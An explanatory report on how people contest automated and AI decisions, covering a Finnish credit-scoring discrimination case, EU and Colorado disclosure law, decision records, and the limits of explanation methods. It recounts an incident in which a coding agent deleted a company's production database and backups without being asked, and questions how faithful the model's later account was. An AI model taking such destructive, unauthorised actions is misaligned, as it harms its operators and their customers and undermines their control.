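# Contesting an AI System's Decisions and Justifications from Outside

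## What it means to contest an AI system's decision

To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and that someone should revoke or change it. Courts, tribunals and complaints desks have long heard such arguments about human decisions. Software now makes or prepares many such decisions, on loans, job applications, welfare debts and the removal of posts from social media. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions that a machine made alone, and several sets of ethical guidelines for AI call for something similar. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found no guidance in those guidelines on what the process should look like or how to build a system that allows for it.

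AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit in July 2015. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, and he asked it to justify the refusal. The decision was based on a statistical scoring model. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the score used gender, age, language and place of residence, and nobody assessed the man's own finances. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the national equality tribunal. In March 2018, more than two and a half years after the refusal, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Finland's data protection authority also intervened. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*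 describes an order to tell a complainant what logic the automatic decision-making followed and what part it played in the credit decision.

The other case involves an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands itself. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that runs software for rental businesses, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports this from the account of the founder, Jer Crane, and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours and affected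 PocketOS's customers. Nobody had asked for the deletion. When Crane asked the model to explain it, the model wrote an account, which Tom's Guide's *I guessed instead of verifying* and Futurism quote from his posts. According to that account, the model had acted on its own to fix a mismatch in credentials and had guessed, without checking, that the command would affect only "staging", a test copy of the system.

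### Explanation, justification, recourse and contest

An explanation describes how a decision came about. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a loan refusal. "The model took the applicant's age into account" may explain the refusal, but it does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. A justification would have to tie age to a policy that the lender may lawfully hold, for instance that the applicant must be of legal age and the loan must end before retirement. A complete and accurate explanation of the Svea Ekonomi score would have listed gender and language, which would have helped the applicant's case against it. The PocketOS account is an explanation with no justification, since nearly every sentence in it is an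 admission of fault.

Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish it from contesting a decision that has already been made. Recourse presumes a cooperative applicant, who accepts that the model treated him properly and trusts the advice to reflect how the model works. Contesting a decision is adversarial because the person suspects that something went wrong, and the organisation has a motive to mask any error, since it could lose trust or face liability if the suspicion proves right.

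Recourse and contestation can both use counterfactuals, which state the result the model would have returned had some input been different, but the same counterfactual is seldom useful for both. "Had your income been 5,000 dollars higher, you would have got the loan" gives an applicant something to work towards, while "Had you been a woman, you would have got the loan" gives him grounds to object but nothing he can work towards. Huang and Grote observe that the two sets of features tend not to overlap, because the traits a decision-maker may not use are mostly traits that people cannot easily change. Of the four traits in the Svea Ekonomi score, the applicant could readily have changed only his address, and advice to move to town would not have addressed the discrimination. A lender can therefore give honest, workable recourse advice without giving the applicant any basis for an objection.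 Recourse does not apply to PocketOS's customers, because nothing they did led to the deletion.

An objector needs a ground, which is a specific fact or argument that, if accepted, is a reason to overturn the decision. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the GDPR right to contest requires this, and that neither the right to have a human step in nor a general objection to the outcome amounts to contesting a decision. The objector can demand different remedies, and Huang and Grote use "revocation" to cover several of them, including review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. A deletion can't be revoked the way a lender's refusal can, so in the agent's case the objector would demand that the data be restored and the loss made good.

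Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the question of whether an organisation can defensibly use a model on a whole population, and they place the burden of answering it on developers and the organisations that deploy the model. When a single decision is contested, by contrast, the person who received it has to find the error. This report uses "justification" in its ordinary sense, which also covers the reasons for a single decision.

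### Three kinds of outsider

The affected person is anyone the system's decision is about or harms. They usually see the outcome and any notice that came with it, and they know some things the system may not, such as the true state of their finances. In the EU, an applicant rejected by a fully automated system can contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), adds that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. PocketOS's customers were in a worse position because they saw their software stop working but had no decision letter to answer. Crane's company also bore the loss, but it had put the agent to work, so he could at least question the model.

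A reviewer hears a challenge to a particular decision and can uphold or reverse that decision. Lyons and colleagues distinguish internal review, by the body that made the decision, from external review, by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. Internal reviewers have easy access to the records and can correct mistakes quickly, but they work for the party under challenge. External reviewers are independent, though courts are slow and expensive. External reviewers may also see more than the affected person does. Mondaq reports that, under the EU ruling, a company that claims trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may have.

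Auditors examine the system as a whole, with whatever access to its workings they are given. They can find patterns that a single refusal doesn't show, such as speakers of one language scoring lower across thousands of applications. But an audit does not by itself get any applicant a loan. Dignum and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that appeals lead to local changes in an algorithm's behavior and audits lead to global ones.

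### Why the system's own reasons settle so little

If Svea Ekonomi had sent its applicant a page of reasons written by its own software, those reasons might have been wrong about what drove the score. Even accurate reasons would only have explained how the refusal came about, and the refusal could still have been unacceptable. For the reasons to count in the decision's favour, somebody has to check them against something the system did not produce, such as a payslip, a lending rule, a server log or the file of a comparable applicant. Outsiders often have none of these and may have only the system's own reasons to examine.

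Sometimes the reason for a decision is hidden, either because the model is too complex for anyone to tell why it gave a result or because its owner treats the workings as a trade secret. The EU ruling arose from such a case in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. Nothing she could see explained the refusal, so she could not say which part of it was mistaken.

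In other cases the system or its operator gives a reason, but it may not be the real one. In the PocketOS case, the model gave its account after the deletion, when the man whose database was gone questioned it. A language model will produce a plausible answer to such a question whether or not the answer matches what caused the action; researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. This is as true of a confession as of a defence. The right remedy depends on the actual cause. If the model did act on a careless guess, a stricter instruction to check first might help, although Crane says the project's configuration already contained explicit safety rules. If the decisive fact was that one call could erase the data and the backups together, the remedy is to change the permissions, and the model's apology distracts from that.

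Scoring models have a version of the problem that involves no false statement. For any one refusal, there are many true counterfactuals, or statements of what would have changed the outcome. Huang and Grote take up Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's warning about "explanation hacking", in which the decision-maker selects the true counterfactuals that serve its interests. An employer may tell a rejected job applicant that he would have been hired with one more year of experience, but not that he would also have been hired if he were white.

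A reviewer may be unable to judge a reason even when it is disclosed and true. The PocketOS account mentions a failure to read Railway's documentation on how storage volumes behave across environments. To decide whether the guess was reasonable, a judge would have to know what a volume is, what the documentation said and what a competent engineer would have assumed. Huang and Grote expect most people to need help with much simpler material, and propose that case workers with legal, statistical and domain knowledge assist them. Publishing more model documentation removes secrecy but does not solve this problem, because it also gives a lay tribunal more to misread.

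Some challenges avoid the difficulty. According to Equinet, the Finnish tribunal based its ruling on what information went into the score and on the fact that nobody had looked at the man's own finances. The tribunal could decide both points without believing, or even understanding, an account of how the model weighed its inputs.

### The steps of a challenge

A challenge passes through six steps, and a failure at any of them wastes the others.

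1. Notice. The affected person must learn that a decision exists and that there is a way to object; a person who never learns this will not use even an excellent appeals process.
2. Ground. They must be able to name what was wrong, or the reviewer has only their displeasure to rule on.
3. Evidence. Something must support the ground, or a flat denial from the operator ends the matter.
4. Argument. The operator must answer and the person must be able to reply, or the operator's first answer stands however weak it is.
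5. Ruling. Someone with the power to reverse the decision must decide, or a well-argued case leaves the decision in force.
6. Remedy. The ruling must change something in the world, or the person has won an opinion.

Many people who could contest a decision never do. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which covered both human and automated removal of content, 245 had chosen not to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some of them did not know how to appeal or expected no reply. Many of the 230 who did appeal lacked instructions or never got a response.

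How much evidence a person needs depends on whether they want a decision reviewed or reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so justify a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They base their account on the triggering standard. This seems right for a first complaint, given how little the affected person can usually see, but it means that a person can meet the standard without getting the decision reversed.

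Dignum and colleagues propose a formal dialogue for the argument step. The operator opens with a bare claim ("Your loan should be rejected"). If the applicant denies it, the operator must give a supporting argument with premises, such as "You cannot apply for a youth loan, because you are over 18". The applicant can then attack a premise or bring a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion, such as that unemployed applicants under 25 do qualify. The exchange continues until it reaches facts in the system's input, such as the age on an identity card, and even these can be disputed if the record is wrong. Whichever side can no longer produce a strong enough argument loses. The scheme is appealing because it gives the operator's first statement no weight of its own. However, it is only a design on paper. Most real disputes would be about which of two arguments is stronger, and the scheme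 leaves that to outside rules or a further round of dispute.

Australia's "robo-debt" scheme failed at the last step. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts, which recipients had to disprove. Lyons and colleagues recount that some recipients won at the administrative appeals tribunal, on grounds that applied to the whole system. The system continued anyway, and the government conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Many people who received debt notices had never contested them.

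### After the decision, or from the start

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which made "contestability" a principle in its own right. Some submitters treated the ability to contest a decision as an end in itself, close to a democratic right, while others saw it as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. If it only serves another principle, such as transparency, an organisation can say that it has met that principle by other means and offer no appeal. Most submitters pictured a human reviewing the decision afterwards, much as in existing procedures for contesting human decisions.

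Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that this comes too late, and that means of contest must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. The most systematic version of the idea comes from Alfrink and colleagues, whose scheme *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. They name five features that a contestable system should have:

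- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over automated decisions
- explanations of the system's behaviour
- a way to request human review and intervention
- tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise the system

They also add six practices for the organisation: safeguards before development begins, "agonistic" development (in which affected people can dispute the modelling choices), quality assurance during development, quality assurance after deployment, risk mitigation and third-party oversight. There is little evidence so far that such designs work; Yurrita et al. describe most earlier research on contestable AI as theoretical.

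A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal months later and still give the applicant something of value, so a good appeals procedure can remedy much of the harm, provided that the lender kept a record for the reviewer to read. The PocketOS agent, however, destroyed the database in nine seconds, and no procedure after the event could have saved it. The only objection that would have helped was one built in beforehand, such as a required confirmation before any command that destroys data.

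## What must be disclosed and recorded before anyone can object

To show where a decision went wrong, a person needs a record of how it was made. Suppose the man whom Svea Ekonomi refused had complained two years later, after the lender had rebuilt its scoring model, moved the cut-off and kept only the word "refused". He could still have called the refusal wrong, but nobody could have shown where the error lay. A clerk might have mistyped his age, the software might have run an outdated version of the model, or a manager might have let the score decide without the authority to do so. Each would be a ground for objection, but he could prove it only if somebody had recorded the relevant input, model version or authority at the time.

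When no record of a decision exists, people usually ask the decision-maker to explain it, but courts distrust explanations obtained this way. In the United States, a court judges a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) recounts how the Supreme Court restated that rule in 2020. An agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones, partly because challengers would otherwise have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

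The problem is worse with a language model. An official who refused a benefit took part in the refusal and may remember it. A model questioned afterwards writes a new text from whatever it is given, such as the session transcript, and may give different reasons if asked again. The account that Crane obtained therefore cannot replace a note of the agent's reasons made before the call, and a server log would show only what the agent did.

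### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes, an independent researcher, calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do four things: explain why the decision came out as it did, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and tests each question by asking whether a record that left it unanswered would still allow all four.

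Brandes's examples are a label in a dataset, the release of an image for an advertising campaign and a change in a clinical-trial registry. The table applies the same questions to the refused loan and the deleted database. Some entries are facts from the two cases, while others describe what the lender or the agent's operator would have had to write down.

| Question | The refused loan | The agent's deletion |
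|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The scoring model's result: this applicant is too great a risk | The agent's conclusion: deleting this storage volume will fix the credential mismatch |
| Why was the matter still open? | Nobody had looked at the man's own finances | The agent had not checked what else the volume held |
| On what material? | His gender, age, language and place of residence, with the values used | The files and error messages the agent had read, and the documentation it had not |
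| Who or what decided? | The model, its version, and whoever at the lender let its score decide | Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, and whoever's credentials it used |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | The cut-off, his score and what each trait contributed | The project's safety rules, and why the agent thought the command complied |
| What resulted, and for how long? | No credit for this purchase; whether the refusal affects later applications | Loss of the production database and backups until someone restores them |
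| What does the result not establish? | That he could not have repaid | That anyone at PocketOS had asked for the deletion |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | His details are correct and the model version is still in force | The command affects only the test copy (it did not) |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the inputs, model version and cut-off | Only in part, since the model may act differently on a second run |
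| Where, and on what grounds, can anyone challenge it? | The lender's complaints desk or the ombudsman, for wrong data or an unlawful trait | A confirmation step before the command; afterwards, a claim for restoration and loss |

An honest answer to the second question would have shown that the loan refusal was weak, without anyone analyzing the model. For the agent, the most useful question is what had to stay true, and somebody could have checked that before the call.

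Brandes treats a model's output as part of the material and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. This matters for the loan because the lender, not the model, decides that anyone who scores below a certain cut-off gets no credit, and an applicant may have a better case against the cut-off than against the score.

Brandes expects the decision-maker to write the record when issuing the decision, and one of the paper's automatic checks flags any record made more than 24 hours later. With an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS, the software would have to write the entry before letting the command run.

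### What a record cannot do

A decision record can look complete but be empty or false. Brandes built a data format for such records, and its basic validation accepted one in which all 19 fields that carry the ten answers were blank. Stricter automatic checks rejected that record, but none rejected a record of a labelling dispute in which Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement. Brandes wrote both the records and the checks, so the exercise doesn't show how common such defects are. But the result for the false record should hold generally, because a program that reads only the record has nothing to compare it with. To catch a false record, someone has to compare it with a log that the decision-maker does not control.

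Staff may also adjust what they write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some respondents described falsified records, including one set that co-workers altered in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards. However, most of those who saw record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive.

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account, and platforms file versions of these statements in a public database. Brandes also examined 25 of these filed statements, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform invoked, although the form has a field for this. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the 25 included a way to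 challenge the decision, but the public form has no field for one, and the Act requires platforms to give that information to the user directly. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. The sample is small and mostly from a single day, so the figures are best read as a warning that a compulsory field does not guarantee a usable reason.

Even a full and truthful record only makes a challenge possible. It is most useful when it documents a bad decision, because a reviewer can apply the stated rule to the listed facts and find the error. But as Brandes notes, it doesn't create a right to contest the decision or a procedure for doing so. The applicant may not even have a right to see the record unless a law grants one.

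### What EU law entitles a person to know

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK, an Austrian customer, had spent years trying to get this information after a phone company refused her a contract.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the credit assessment, to give her the information. The company claimed trade secrecy, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it added nothing after losing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, still declared that the company had complied. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the company's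 information showed a good score, which contradicted the profiling behind the refusal.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

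The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and the complexity of the calculation does not relieve the company of this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. They linked the duty to the right in Article 22 to contest a decision.

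The word "actually" means that if equal weighting gives CK a good score and the phone company received a bad one, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the bad one came about. But the ruling did not entitle her to the expert's means of checking the answer, so she may receive a clear explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

A court or authority can do some of that checking for her, because a company that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must still give the disputed material to the court or authority, which weighs the interests in each case. Austrian law had generally denied access when a business secret was at stake, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow this. The procedure still depends on someone pursuing the claim, and CK's 2019 victory had got her nothing by the time the Court ruled in February 2025.

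Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by certain decisions based on "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. They can obtain an explanation of the decision's main elements and of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" (quoted in Brandes). The GDPR right applies only when a machine decided alone, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a clerk made after considering the system's output.

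It is less clear when people can use this right. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act lists Article 86 with its remedies, separately from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it was not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and people may struggle to enforce it before the rules for those systems apply. A credit applicant should probably not count on it before December 2027.

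### Colorado and the meaning of a reason

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions in seven domains, including employment, housing, lending and insurance, where a software output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. If such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

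The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and provide a human review. But the company need not correct predictions or scores, and it must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It may also withhold trade secrets as long as it notifies the person, and unlike the European rules, the clause on trade secrets does not require the company to show them to an authority or court.

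The statute requires companies to keep records for three years, but only those they reasonably need to demonstrate compliance, which "may include" version identifiers and changelogs. The clause does not mention the cut-off or the values that the software used for a particular applicant. Draft rules under the statute might fill part of this gap. Seyfarth, a law firm, says the drafts presume that software materially influenced a decision when, for instance, the decision-maker saw its score and the outcome matched. It adds that companies could have to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgment.

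The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in draft on 11 August, would require companies to state the principal reasons for a decision "with specificity". Citing internal policies would not be enough. If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose it, for example a risk of property damage of 82 out of 100, and identify the personal data behind it. The same would apply to inferences. A company that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach, even if its model is a black box.

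However, under the same draft, it is specific enough to tell the applicant that the outcome rested on their "health condition information". This is only a category of data, so the applicant can't tell whether the company had the wrong diagnosis, drew a false conclusion from the right one, or used information it should have ignored.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed on 24 October in response to a later draft dated 6 October. Thornhill compares two notices to a rejected job applicant, one that names "employment information" and another that reports four recorded months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve. The second notice lets the applicant dispute the record, how the company applied the requirement, or the inference it drew.

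Thornhill has the better argument, although categories have some advantages, since companies can generate them cheaply for every applicant and they reveal little about the model. Two sample notices in the August draft support Thornhill. One tells a home buyer that her income is above a programme limit of 75,000 dollars, which she can check against a payslip. The other tells a student that the reasons for a partial scholarship are "your income, financial information contained in your bank statements, and your High School GPA", so he can't tell which of them hurt him or by how much. Both notices would be short and easy to read, so a company can state the rule and still use plain language.

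The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited formal comments until at least 26 October 2026, and the office must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

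These rights would have been of little use to PocketOS's customers. Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions about a person, and the Colorado statute applies only to its seven domains. The deletion harmed the customers but wasn't a decision about any of them, so any right to see the agent's logs would have to come from elsewhere, such as their contracts.

### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

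A loan officer who rejects an applicant may not know why he did it. He may have disliked the applicant's accent but sincerely believe the reason was income. Nobody asks him to explain what happened in his brain, and it is fair to ask why software should face a stricter demand.

Zerilli and colleagues made this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which reviewed evidence that human decision-making is often opaque and argued that some proposals for explainable AI set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. Other philosophers, including Taylor and the co-authors Karlan and Kugelberg, have also raised the double-standard worry. The worry is also practical, because a lender that must explain every refusal may give up an accurate model for a worse one that is easier to describe.

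Zerilli and colleagues still saw a place for explanation, but they thought it should justify a machine's decision in the terms people use for their own, such as low income or missed payments, and leave out the machine's inner architecture. On this view the duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* looks reasonable, because the judges did not accept a formula as an explanation and asked for something CK could follow. The objection has more force against the Vienna expert's list, which goes well beyond what anyone could get from a loan officer.

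Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) offers a reply. She argues that people have an interest in being able to speak up for themselves within the institutions that hold power over them, which she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules so that they can plan to meet them, and how the institution applied those rules in their case so that they can spot mistakes and hold someone responsible. This argument applies to human decision-makers too. An official who refuses a benefit without giving reasons leaves the claimant just as unable to argue, so if there is a double standard, the answer is to demand reasons from officials as well.

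Public law often requires this kind of disclosure already. Brandes cites an Australian statute under which officials who must give written reasons have to set out their findings on the material facts and refer to the evidence. If a company's notice about its software's decision names only "health condition information", it discloses less than the statute requires of an official.

Vredenburgh's reply depends on explanations helping people in practice, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which explanations alone did not prompt participants to question the decision-making process as a whole, and another in which counterfactuals revealed inconsistencies in the system, which led participants to challenge it. The 14 regulation experts whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed also warned that neither explanation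 nor contestation is effective if the policy behind a system is flawed. This evidence weakens the case for long explanations more than the case for short ones that name the rule and the facts.

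## Which grounds are enough to overturn a decision

Even when a notice names the rule and the facts behind a refusal, the applicant still has to find an objection that obliges the lender to change its answer. Saying that the model makes mistakes is not enough, because every model makes some and this refusal may not be one of them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use definitions and short proofs to determine what evidence would be enough. They conclude that the standard methods for explaining a model are too weak, but that three other kinds of evidence can succeed.

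They get a definite answer partly because they ask only about reversing a single decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability much more broadly, as whatever lets people challenge, scrutinise or influence a system's present or future decisions. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on eight properties, such as traceability, auditing and ease of complaint. A lender could score well on most of these without having decided which complaints should succeed.

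### What counts as a correct decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Nobody can observe on the day of the application whether someone will, so the bank estimates this from things it can measure, such as income and debts. For an applicant $i$, let $y^{(i)}$ be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision of 1 is an approval and 0 is a refusal.

The *normatively correct* decision follows the fact itself, $d^*(i) = y^{(i)}$, so the bank should approve her exactly if she would repay.

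The *epistemically correct* decision follows what her true data warrant. Write $p(x)$ for the real probability that a person with data $x$ repays, and $\tau$ for the threshold above which the bank lends:

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is a value judgment. A bank that sets it at 0.8 will turn away many people who would have repaid, and it accepts this to avoid bad loans.

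The *actual* decision depends on what the bank has, which is the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the data on file, $\tilde x$. Either may be wrong:

$$\hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a lender requires a 0.8 chance of repayment and a woman's true data give her a 0.7 chance, refusing her a loan is epistemically correct. The same refusal is normatively wrong if she would in fact have repaid. If her real chance was 0.9 but the model put it at 0.7, the refusal was epistemically wrong, whether or not she would have repaid.

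Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" if it fits the decision-maker's own aim and threshold, even if others consider these unjust. They chose this standard for a practical reason. Most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that believes in its lending policy has no good answer to someone who shows that a refusal violated it. This reasoning depends on both sides wanting an accurate decision. A bank that loses little by turning away a good customer may not care much about accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate in such cases.

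An objector can aim at four levels of error. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest.

| Level | What the objector shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for someone with similar data | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar data gets a decision that the data do not warrant | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with common sense |
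| Epistemic contestability | This person's true data do not warrant this decision | Wrong input data, predictive multiplicity |
| Normative contestability | This decision gets the fact itself wrong | Overruling evidence |

If the data on file are right, an applicant who proves that her own decision was unwarranted has also proved an error in her neighbourhood, since the neighbourhood includes her. But proving an error in the neighbourhood does not prove that her own decision was unwarranted. Normative contestability comes last because it gives the strongest reason to reverse a decision, but it does not include the level before it. A refusal can be unwarranted by the data even when the applicant would have defaulted.

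### Why a strange explanation proves only an error nearby

Most methods for explaining a scoring model change the input and observe how the output changes. A counterfactual search looks for data very similar to the applicant's that would have received the opposite decision. LIME generates many invented applicants similar to the real one, records the model's estimate for each, and fits a weighted sum of their features to those estimates. The sign of each weight shows whether more of that feature raised or lowered the estimate among these similar applicants. An Anchor is a set of conditions, such as a loan term above 31 months, under which the model's decision almost never changes for similar applicants.

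People can compare the output of such methods with common sense, and the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas suggested that this is how explanations help someone contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Hardly anyone thinks that asking for more money should improve one's chances. The tree was deliberately overfitted and had an accuracy of 68%. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

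Even so, the absurdity does not prove that the applicant should have received the loan. A counterexample from the same work shows why (one number is changed slightly here because the original falls exactly on the threshold). Suppose each applicant has a single score $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank lends above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this chance as $2x$ for scores below 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ for the rest, so its estimate rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls back to 0.

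An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal. The search finds a neighbour with a score of 0.26, who gets an estimate of 0.52 and an approval. Two people this similar should get the same answer. The bank should have refused them both, because their true chances are only 0.2 and 0.26, so its mistake was approving the neighbour.

The theorem behind this example assumes that the two people deserve the same decision and lie within a chosen distance of each other. Since their decisions differed, one must be wrong, but a reviewer can't tell from the explanation which one.

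LIME gives even weaker grounds for overturning a decision. The theorem for LIME assumes that common sense is right about the direction in which a feature works, that the invented applicants all lie nearby and their features vary independently, and that the fitted sum is close enough to the model. If LIME then reports the opposite direction, the model's estimate is wrong somewhere nearby, but every decision there may still be correct. For example, at a score of 0.6 the same bad model gives an estimate of 0.8, and the estimate wrongly falls as the score rises. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that score.

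An Anchor can conflict with a rule that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose an Anchor predicts refusal for 95% of the sampled similar applicants who match it. If more than 5% of all the sampled applicants match it and also fall under a correct rule that calls for approval, some of them are wrongly refused. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the complainant need not be one of them.

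They seem to concede too little. If the rule holds without exception and applies to the complainant, then refusing her was wrong (their counterexample describes someone to whom the rule does not apply). But in that case the rule alone is enough to show this, and she does not need the Anchor. Few rules of thumb hold without exception, either. For example, a very high salary may not be enough to justify a loan if the applicant has large debts.

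A conflict with common sense is therefore a fair reason to ask for a second look, especially when it is as plain as the one in the credit data. But the applicant needs other grounds to get the decision reversed.

### Models that disagree about the same person

Two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about one loan applicant. Whoever trains a model makes some choices deliberately, such as the type of model, some by convention, such as the learning rate, and some arbitrarily, such as the random seed. A different seed would have given the lender a different model, and often nothing in the lender's data or knowledge of lending would show which of the two is better. Researchers call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. They call disagreement among these models about a particular case predictive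 multiplicity.

Suppose that the lender trains 100 equally good models and runs one applicant's data through all of them. 38 approve the loan and 62 refuse it. One of these answers is epistemically correct, although nobody knows which. If it is approval, 62 models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 38 are wrong. At least 38 are wrong either way, so for a model drawn at random

$$P(\hat d \neq d) \;\geq\; \min(0.38,\ 0.62) = 0.38.$$

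The bound of 0.38 is the least chance that a randomly drawn model errs on this case. It is different from the chance that this refusal was wrong, though the two are easily confused. If refusal is the correct answer, the lender was right and all the errors belong to the 38 models that would have approved. The bound would still have been 0.38 if the lender had drawn one of those 38 models and approved the loan. To estimate the chance that this refusal was wrong, a reviewer would also need to know how likely approval was to be right for such an applicant before considering the models' decisions, and how often the majority of such models is right.

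The bound also cannot exceed 0.5, because the smaller of two shares is at most half. Predictive multiplicity alone therefore cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. It seems better suited to what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard, although Freiesleben and colleagues count it among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. A split of 38 to 62 is a good reason for a person to look at the file, since the outcome may have depended on a random seed. But a reviewer who reversed the refusal because of the split alone would be following the minority of the models.

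The theorem assumes that the data on file are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the same training process. The lender could therefore reply that it has good reason to think its model is better than the other 99. If it does, the bound no longer applies to its model, and the applicant should ask for the test results that support the claim.

Small sets of models also make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose models would split evenly on an applicant, but the lender trains only two. They agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree the other half, giving 0.5, so the estimate averages 0.25 instead of the true 0.5. Even agreement among 100 models is weak evidence that a decision is correct, because models trained on the same faulty data may all make the same mistake.

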